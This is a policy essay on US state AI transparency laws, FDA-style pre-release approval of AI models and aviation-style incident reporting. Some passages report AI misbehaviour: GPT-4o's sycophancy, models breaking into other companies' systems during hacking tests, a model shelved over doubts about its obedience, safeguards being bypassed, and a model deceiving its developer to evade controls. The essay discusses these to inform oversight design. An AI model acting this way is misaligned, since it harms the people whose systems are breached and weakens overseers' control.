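In California, a large developer's plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if the model is, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. If the developer materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The report on each new model must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. The developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed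 and keep the full text for five years. It also has separate duties covering incidents, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The public can't see these summaries.

New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The original bill also required audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that provision was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence.

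The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's Senate passed restores the audit. The auditor sees the documents without redactions, and the developer then has to publish the auditor's report with any sensitive parts removed. That version also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which would make it much easier to compare companies.

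These laws don't cover most of what people complain about in AI. A risk counts as catastrophic in California and Illinois only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm comes about in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself falls outside the definition, even if it does the same to others. The laws also don't require developers to disclose how people use their models, which is one of the subjects developers disclose least about. A different California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

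### Who can act on the information?

Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if somebody understands the information, can act on it, and has enough power to make the company respond. Restaurant hygiene grades, long the textbook example of success, now look less convincing. After Los Angeles made restaurants display a letter grade in 1998, economists found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader showed that nearby counties without new grades had the same fall, because a large salmonella outbreak had ended. The effect of these simple grades is so uncertain that nobody should expect too much from a long document on an AI developer's website.

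The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities law, which requires companies to publish the facts and lets investors judge them. An investor who dislikes what she reads can sell her shares, and she can sue if the company lied. Someone who reads that a developer has poor protection against biological weapons can stop using its chatbot, but she remains in just as much danger. She can't sue under these state laws either, because only the attorney general can enforce the publication duties.

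The readers who matter are mostly officials, journalists, researchers, insurers and business customers. What they can do depends on how specific the documents are, and the laws give developers a reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan. A developer that promises to test every model for 30 days would break its plan by stopping after 29, so it is safer promising only "appropriate testing". A state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the right amount of detail as a question California still has to settle. Some of its co-authors have a personal stake in these laws, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and now works at Anthropic.

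Even when a developer makes a precise promise, somebody has to check whether it is kept. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stricter rules, but the text of the law supports its objection. Illinois's audits will help if the auditors are independent, but an auditor who checks a company against a vague plan will find that it complied.

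The fines are also small. OpenAI took in about $1 million in revenue every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine could still hurt a company's reputation or help people who sue it over an injury, and those risks probably deter companies more than the fine itself.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing what competitors already know and giving more sensitive facts only to the government, if it can keep them safe. They think developers could disclose much more before facing a real trade-off. The gap between what IBM and xAI disclose supports this view, at least for the companies that disclose least. Developers can divide security information in a similar way. They can safely say that a model might help someone attack a power station, but they should not publish the instructions. The table shows one way to match information with the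 people who can use it.

| Information | Who should get it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, tests and main results | The public | Compare developers and notice broken promises |
| How people use the model, with names removed | Approved researchers | Look for harm that the developer missed |
| The exact method of defeating a safeguard | Affected developers first, the public later | Fix it before attackers learn of it |
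| Risks of models in internal use | A government office with technical staff | Question the developer and warn other agencies |
| Full safety records | An independent auditor | Check that the published version is true |

Courts may also limit what a state can demand. California once required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on disputed subjects, and the state later gave up that part of the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that disclosure rules are legally safer when they ask for uncontroversial facts. A test result is closer to an uncontroversial fact than a developer's view of how much risk is acceptable.

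Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for harm. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after the 2021 leaks, company lawyers had begun screening and sometimes blocking research on children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. If AI developers have to publish whatever they find, some will be tempted to test less, so a law should require certain tests as well as publication of the results. None of the three states does this in any detail.

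### Whistleblowers

Much of what the public knows about tobacco and Facebook came from people who copied documents without permission. Frances Haugen, a product manager, took thousands of pages from Facebook in 2021, including its research on teenagers. AI companies have tried to prevent such disclosures. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

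Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. An employee who saw her company skip a promised safety test might have had no protection, since breaking a company policy isn't usually illegal. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published plan, so an employee who reports this is protected. This is probably the best argument for publishing the plans, because the people who were supposed to run a test would know it never happened, while few outsiders could tell.

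Under the law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

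But these protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who learned of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections also exclude contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models. The new law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists. That keeps dangerous details out of the newspapers, but if officials ignore a warning, the employee can't safely take it to the press, as Haugen did.

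## Should a model need approval before release, as a drug does?

California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish safety plans, but no developer there needs government permission to release a model. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell a new medicine until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, wants a similar approval process for AI companies, as Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

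Hinton made the proposal in a podcast interview in October 2026. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says he argued that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. He doesn't want to halt AI, because he considers it too valuable to science, medicine and education. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), adds that the idea came up at a private briefing for US senators that he had just attended.

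### What a drug company has to prove

The American system of drug approval grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved a medicine in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, would not approve the drug without more evidence. In 1962 Congress also required companies to show that a drug works.

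The table shows the steps a new drug now goes through. The trial sizes and lengths come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators can learn from the FDA.

| Step | Typical size and length | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Varies | Rules out drugs too toxic to give to people |
| Phase 1 trial | Fewer than 100 people, several months | Finds a safe dose |
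| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred patients, up to two years | Gives early evidence of whether the drug works, and of side effects |
| Phase 3 trial | Up to 3,000 people, one to four years | Checks the benefit in a larger group and finds less common side effects |
| FDA review | Usually 6 to 12 months | Lets specialists check the company's data and inspect its sites |
| Monitoring after approval | As long as the drug is on sale | Finds rare or slow harms |

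A drug company and the FDA agree before a trial on what it will measure, so the company can't pick whichever result looks best afterward. The burden of proof stays on the company throughout, so if the results are unclear, it has to produce better ones or give up. With most other products, including AI models in the United States, the government would have to show that the product is dangerous.

This burden makes companies find out things they would otherwise have little reason to learn. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs that it had approved on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged most of the 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years. Between 2011 and 2020, only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. Companies dropped some of the others for commercial reasons, but many failed even though their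 makers had thought them promising enough to spend millions on.

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes this as the main lesson for AI. It adds that AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected whether products do any good, while the FDA considers both. For example, a company can sell a chatbot as a tutor without showing that students learn more from it.

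AI developers do test their models, and some act on the results. OpenAI shelved its newest model shortly before Hinton's interview because tests raised doubts about whether it would obey users and stay within its permissions. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as a pass. A regulator would also need to know whether a test measures anything that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often come before death. In a later placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Similarly, a model could score well on a safety benchmark and still be unsafe.

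### The shorter route for similar devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as heart valves, could do severe harm and usually need full approval. For most Class II devices, the maker only has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a trial on patients. This spares makers years of unnecessary work when a product, such as a new thermometer, differs only slightly from existing ones.

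However, small differences between devices can add up. In 2005 the FDA let DePuy sell a metal hip implant by this route. The company recalled it in 2010, after records from Britain showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the claims of similarity behind the implant back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Nobody had tested the implant itself in patients before it went on sale.

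A developer could easily make the same argument, since most new models are successors to old ones. But a model built much like the last one can have new abilities, which are often what make it dangerous. If AI law has a shorter approval route, a model should qualify based on what tests show it can do. Comparing each model with a fixed standard rather than with the previous release would also stop risk from rising gradually over several versions.

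### What tests before sale can't find

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). If the drug harms one patient in 10,000, the chance falls to 26 percent, and a single case may look like a coincidence. So the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval, using reports from companies, doctors and patients.

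These reports work best for unusual illnesses. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway among older people with arthritis. About 20 million Americans took it between 1999 and 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it after a new trial revealed the danger. The FDA also has less power once a drug is on sale. The AI Now Institute finds that a company has the strongest reason to cooperate just before approval, when it can't earn anything from the product without the regulator's consent.

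Rare failures that testing misses are a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. With a billion weekly users who have one conversation each, the failure would happen about 1,000 times a week. The risk is higher still because people who want to misuse a model search for a request that gets past its safeguards, whereas a drug's side effects usually occur without anyone trying to cause them.

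On the other hand, if a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, while drugs stay in people's bathroom cabinets after a recall. The developer can also search its usage records for signs of trouble, although that raises privacy problems. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, at least for those that could do serious harm.

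### Approve the model or its uses?

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and used the FDA's process for Class III medical devices as its guide. It concludes that foundation models are more novel than these devices and at least as complex, and that they may pose equally severe risks. It recommends requiring approval before a foundation model reaches the market, because that is when its risks begin to spread. Regulators would also get advance notice of large training runs, outside auditors would test the models, and some risky uses would need a second approval.

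The AI Now Institute would require approval for particular uses of AI. A regulator can check whether software for reading X-rays finds tumours, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general model. For general models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks that spread from bank to bank. It would also require developers to document those models, so that people who assess a finished product know what is inside it. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

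The Ada Lovelace Institute's own example supports AI Now on this point. In this hypothetical, software guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood, and its maker tests it at 15 clinics with 50 patients each, aiming for 98 percent accuracy. A chatbot that plans holidays, writes software and answers questions about chest pain has no comparable success rate. The institute partly concedes this, since its list of the analogy's limits includes the narrow range of risks that the FDA assesses.

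But approving uses alone would leave a serious gap, because a criminal who wants a model to break into a hospital's computers won't apply for approval. Some dangers come with the model itself, whoever builds on it. It therefore makes sense to require approval of the model itself for a few severe dangers that testers know how to look for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to regulate most other risks by use. Approval would mean only that the model had passed those tests, so it shouldn't let a developer advertise the model as safe in general.

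If a rule covers particular uses, regulators would do better to look at how people actually use a model than at what its developer claims. The FDA generally decides whether software is a medical device by what its maker intends it for. A company that offers an app as a treatment for depression will probably need the agency's permission, but a general chatbot can talk to a depressed person every night without it, as long as its developer doesn't say that it treats anything.

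Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises a 2025 study in which outside experts wrote about eight fields. In four of these, including medicines and aviation, strict testing before release gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Regulators of cybersecurity and banking use tests more to learn about risks than to decide on penalties. The experts on gene editing and nanotechnology found risks easier to judge once the technology had a particular use, which again supports AI Now. The experts on medicines warned that emphasising testing before sale may weaken monitoring afterwards. Experts in all eight fields agreed that early choices about how to test are hard to undo.

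Microsoft's own staff drew these lessons from the experts' work, and the company sells AI products, has invested heavily in OpenAI and would gain from flexible rules. But it has also lobbied for licensing, according to the AI Now Institute, which asks whether licences would favour companies that are already large. So Microsoft has reasons to support both flexible rules and licensing. Its finding about uses is more credible because AI Now, a frequent critic of large technology companies, reached much the same conclusion.

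### What delay costs

Drug regulators have a reason to be too slow. Delaying a good drug can kill people, just as approving a dangerous one can. But an official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, while few families ever learn that a drug stuck in review would have saved someone.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the FDA's caution has done. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the 1962 law cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them better on average. His critics reply that the number had begun to fall before the law, and that keeping useless drugs off the market does no harm. The evidence on slow reviews is clearer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained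 a total of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that were approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

Before 1992, much of the delay in drug approvals came from applications waiting in a queue for review, which made nobody safer. An AI regulator with too few engineers would create a similar backlog. Charging companies fees is one way to pay for staff, and fees supplied about half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion in 2023. But AI Now objects that this arrangement requires the agency to account regularly for its budget to the companies it regulates.

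Approval also favours large companies. The billion dollars Hinton mentioned is about nine days of OpenAI's revenue, but it would keep out almost any university or start-up. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. That would be reasonable for risks that grow with the number of users, but a small company's model could be as useful to a terrorist as a large company's.

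In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug approval should be. A useless drug can look good in a trial by chance, and by convention the FDA accepts about a 2.5 percent risk of that. Accepting a higher risk would mean approving more useless drugs, some with harmful side effects, but rejecting fewer good ones. Isakov and colleagues used data on the death and disability that each disease causes to find the level of risk at which approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones together do the least harm.

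For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best level was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times looser than the convention, because people with little time and no good treatment should accept more risk of a bad drug. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, somewhat stricter than the convention.

For AI, this means asking what people lose while they wait. A slightly better chatbot is closer to the prostate cancer case, since its users still have the old one. A model that finds flaws in hospital software while criminals are already exploiting them is closer to the pancreatic cancer case. But Isakov and colleagues count a bad drug's harm to the patients who take it, who are also the people who might benefit. When a model helps someone attack a power station, the people who lose electricity may never have used the model. A developer's or user's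 willingness to take a risk can't justify imposing that risk on other people.

### When is a test worth the delay?

Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm. A three-month test would catch 80 percent of such cases in time to prevent the harm, but the public would lose 1 unit of benefit for each month of delay. If the harm would be 100 units, the test prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 100, or 1.6 units of harm on average, which is less than the 3 units of benefit lost. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the test prevents 16 units on average, far more than the benefit lost. The harm prevented equals the benefit lost when the harm would be about 190 units.

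Now add a two-week test that catches only half of the dangerous cases but costs 0.5 units in delay.

| Test | Net result if the harm is 100 | Net result if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Two weeks | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Three months | 1.6 − 3 = −1.4 | 16 − 3 = 13 |

A short test is best unless the possible harm is large. This supports a quick check on every frontier model, with longer tests only for those that might do very great damage.

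Nobody knows the real chance of serious harm, but if the harm is 1,000 units, the long test would be worth running even if the chance were 0.4 percent. The quality of the test matters more than the exact chance. If it caught 20 percent of dangerous cases instead of 80 percent, it would save only 4 units, barely more than is lost to the delay. The saving also shrinks if a rival releases an equally dangerous model during those three months, so a test that binds every developer prevents more harm than one that binds a single company. Some tests also raise false alarms, which delay safe models further.

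### Models that change every few months

A drug stays the same for decades, so a company can spend years testing it and still sell it for a long time. A leading AI model may be out of date within months. If approval took as long as Phase 3 trials, the public would only have access to obsolete models, while developers used the newest ones themselves.

The FDA has faced a milder form of this problem with medical software. It lets a company submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without asking again, but it needs new approval for a new use. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer update an approved model without new approval, as long as each version passes an agreed set of tests.

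Requiring approval before release might not have stopped the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and a regulator might not have thought to require one either. In that case, the update would have passed, and only monitoring after release would have caught the problem. The regulator could then have required a test for the next version, much as the FDA has learned from its own failures.

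Some harm also happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into other companies' systems three times. A rule that applied only to sales would not have prevented these break-ins. The FDA, by contrast, must consent before a company gives an experimental drug to the first volunteer. A rule modeled more closely on drug approval would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before letting a powerful new model act on the open internet, even in a test.

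### What governments were doing in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, in much the same way as other laws regulate toys and lifts. A manufacturer checks that its product meets the legal requirements, puts a CE mark on it and sells it. For most high-risk uses of AI, the company does the assessment itself and doesn't need official approval. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

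Developers of foundation models have had separate duties since August 2025. All of them must document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and notify the Commission of the model, but they don't need permission to release it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, and it can order a model off the market. So Europe requires checks before sale mainly for particular uses of AI, as AI Now would, but it mostly lets companies do the checks themselves.

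The US government moved closer to approving models before release in 2026, while denying that it was doing so. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the signed order is voluntary and doesn't authorise any licensing requirement.

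The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a scheme could fail if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that the department could stop a model without a licensing law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed an export licence. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

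On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

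*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The term seems fair, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight will be reluctant to refuse a request for access. The table compares this system with the FDA's.

| | FDA approval of a drug | US review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Officially no |
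| What does the government assess? | Safety and benefit for a stated use | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Who can read the standard? | Anyone | Selected companies, and parts are classified |
| What happens if officials object? | The company can't sell the drug | No published procedure |
| Does the public learn the reasons? | Yes, for drugs the FDA approves | No |

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of the hacking tasks in the test would help developers train models to pass it, and might help attackers too. But the executive order classifies only the test and the threshold for covered models (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*), and the White House has withheld the rest of the framework too. In August, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White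 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

Keeping an AI review framework secret removes much of what makes drug approval useful. Drug companies can plan their trials because they know what the FDA will ask for, and other scientists learn from the results. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favours large companies, because they have read the framework and most open-source developers have not. A review before release most needs to reach those developers, because nobody can withdraw their models once they are published.

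The June episode is a reason to write proper rules, whatever one thinks of the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. The department's legal power to issue such orders is also uncertain. Mayer Brown finds that it had long told companies that remote use of software did not count as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued.

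A law that required approval would face a First Amendment problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include protections for free speech, whether or not weights count as speech. If courts decide that they do, the government couldn't simply copy the FDA's process. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film isn't protected speech. The FDA instead requires a company to prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it.

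## Can AI learn from accidents the way aviation does?

Testing before release will always miss some dangers, so regulators also have to learn from what goes wrong afterwards. Civil aviation is the usual model. One agency investigates crashes, and a separate system collects reports of near misses in the hope of preventing future crashes.

### How one crew's mistake reaches other crews

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

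The earlier near miss became known because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes, but it can't write rules or impose fines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does that. This separation matters because the FAA's own mistakes may have helped cause a crash. The NTSB invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute engineers, but not lawyers or insurers. People suing for damages can't use its report as evidence. The Department of Transportation must respond to each recommendation within 90 days, but it can refuse to adopt it.

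The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to collect reports of near misses. The FAA pays for it, and NASA, which has no power over pilots, runs it. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days won't be fined or have her licence suspended. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

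One report from 2023 concerned Gipper, a radio beacon near which planes sometimes circle while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart disagreed about the direction of the turn, so a controller could have expected a plane to go one way while its pilot went the other. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to such a report:

1. Two analysts with experience in aviation read it within five working days.
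2. If they see a hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter.
3. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip of the form that carries her name, which is her proof of filing, and destroy the original.
4. Reports that they choose for fuller analysis go into a public database without names.

The Gipper alert went to an FAA office, which confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control centre, and expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

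By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports help reveal patterns. For example, they contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. Pilots have good reason to trust the system. Its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

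### How much of the safety comes from reporting?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that airline passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of AI incident databases, repeats the common view that shared accident records account for much of the improvement.

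Nobody knows how much ASRS has improved safety, because engines, simulators, radar and weather forecasts all improved over the same decades. After the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which directly helps prevent the same kind of accident. NASA calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because, as the FAA warns, many people never file one and some file mainly to reduce their own blame.

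Collecting data on near misses also doesn't prevent accidents unless someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had these records but had not moved the helicopter route.

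### Hospitals and railways

American hospitals have tried to learn from mistakes in the same way, with much less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had reported 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in their care. When staff didn't report an event, they usually hadn't thought they needed to. A follow-up published in 2025 found that hospitals still failed to record about half of such harm.

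Hospitals have plenty of incidents to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. But hospitals lacked a shared definition of what to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames fragmented and inconsistent reporting on the lack of a common framework. No national body investigates the worst cases as the NTSB does in aviation.

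The railway version of ASRS is an even better comparison, because NASA runs that too. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. One likely reason so few joined is that the programme needs each employer's agreement. Railway workers fear their employers as well as the regulator, and the programme can protect them from an employer's discipline only if that employer signs up. Pilots mostly fear the FAA, which can promise every pilot in the country that it won't suspend their licence.

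AI companies are more like the railways in this respect. An engineer at OpenAI has no government licence to lose, so a regulator's promise of leniency is worth little to her. She is more likely to worry about her job and her shares. A confidential reporting system for AI workers would therefore need a law against retaliation that covers every developer, including those that have not agreed to take part.

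### Designing a system for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. They suggest that AI may need separate systems, with compulsory reports for severe harm and voluntary ones for near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar case for Europe, citing the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

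Compulsory reporting can work, but the rules must define precisely what has to be reported. American states require companies to report stolen personal data, and a study that Wei and Heim cite found that this reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

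*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model is safe enough, with evidence for each claim, and anything that weakens one of the claims counts as an incident. If a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur attack a power grid, and then finds someone using it to do so, it would have to report this within 24 hours, even if the attack fails.

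This follows nuclear practice. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of service for eight hours, even though nothing suggested a meltdown would occur. Ortega admits that developers would want to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims.

The table compares his proposal with ASRS and with California's law, SB 53.

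| | ASRS | California | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | Developers must; members of the public may | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts? | Anything that seemed unsafe | Four kinds of event, three of them only after harm | Any event that weakens a safety claim |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours |
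| Who receives the report? | NASA | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A government agency |
| What can the recipient do? | Warn others | Inform other officials | Investigate, and order changes at every relevant developer |

Ortega's agency would both investigate accidents and make rules, as the nuclear regulator does. Combining these roles would allow quick changes, but the agency would lack the NTSB's freedom to blame the regulator. His proposal covers only models that the public can use, although he notes that it could be extended to models used internally.

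Wei and Heim doubt that a voluntary system like ASRS would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely, their workers have almost no unions, and incidents happen in every industry that uses the models. They want both users and companies to report incidents. In a European survey, 81 percent of people who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10 percent told a government agency. An AI incident reporting system that relied on users writing to a regulator would therefore miss most of the incidents they know about.

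### What exists in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). An incident must involve harm to be reportable, unless a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Even then, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether the risk has increased until somebody has investigated, and the report is meant to lead to that investigation.

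An AI incident report in California only has to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. An investigator would want much more. The form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's version, what the user was doing, which outside tools the model could reach, and what safeguards it had. California's reports are confidential, and the state's first public summary, with companies' names removed, isn't due until 2027.

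The European Union asks for more. The voluntary code of practice for its AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that under the code's third draft, developers would also report the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

Volunteers and researchers fill part of the gap with the AI Incident Database, which has collected public reports since 2020. Its entries include a patrol robot that drove homeless people away and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. NASA received more than 233 aviation safety reports on an average working day in 2023.

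The AI database relies mainly on news stories and has no investigators, so its entries rarely explain why something went wrong. Its numbers have risen, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a raw count could rise either because AI is more harmful or because it is more widely used. Aviation solves this problem by dividing accidents by flights. Doing the same for AI would require knowing how much people use each model and for what, and developers disclose very little about that.

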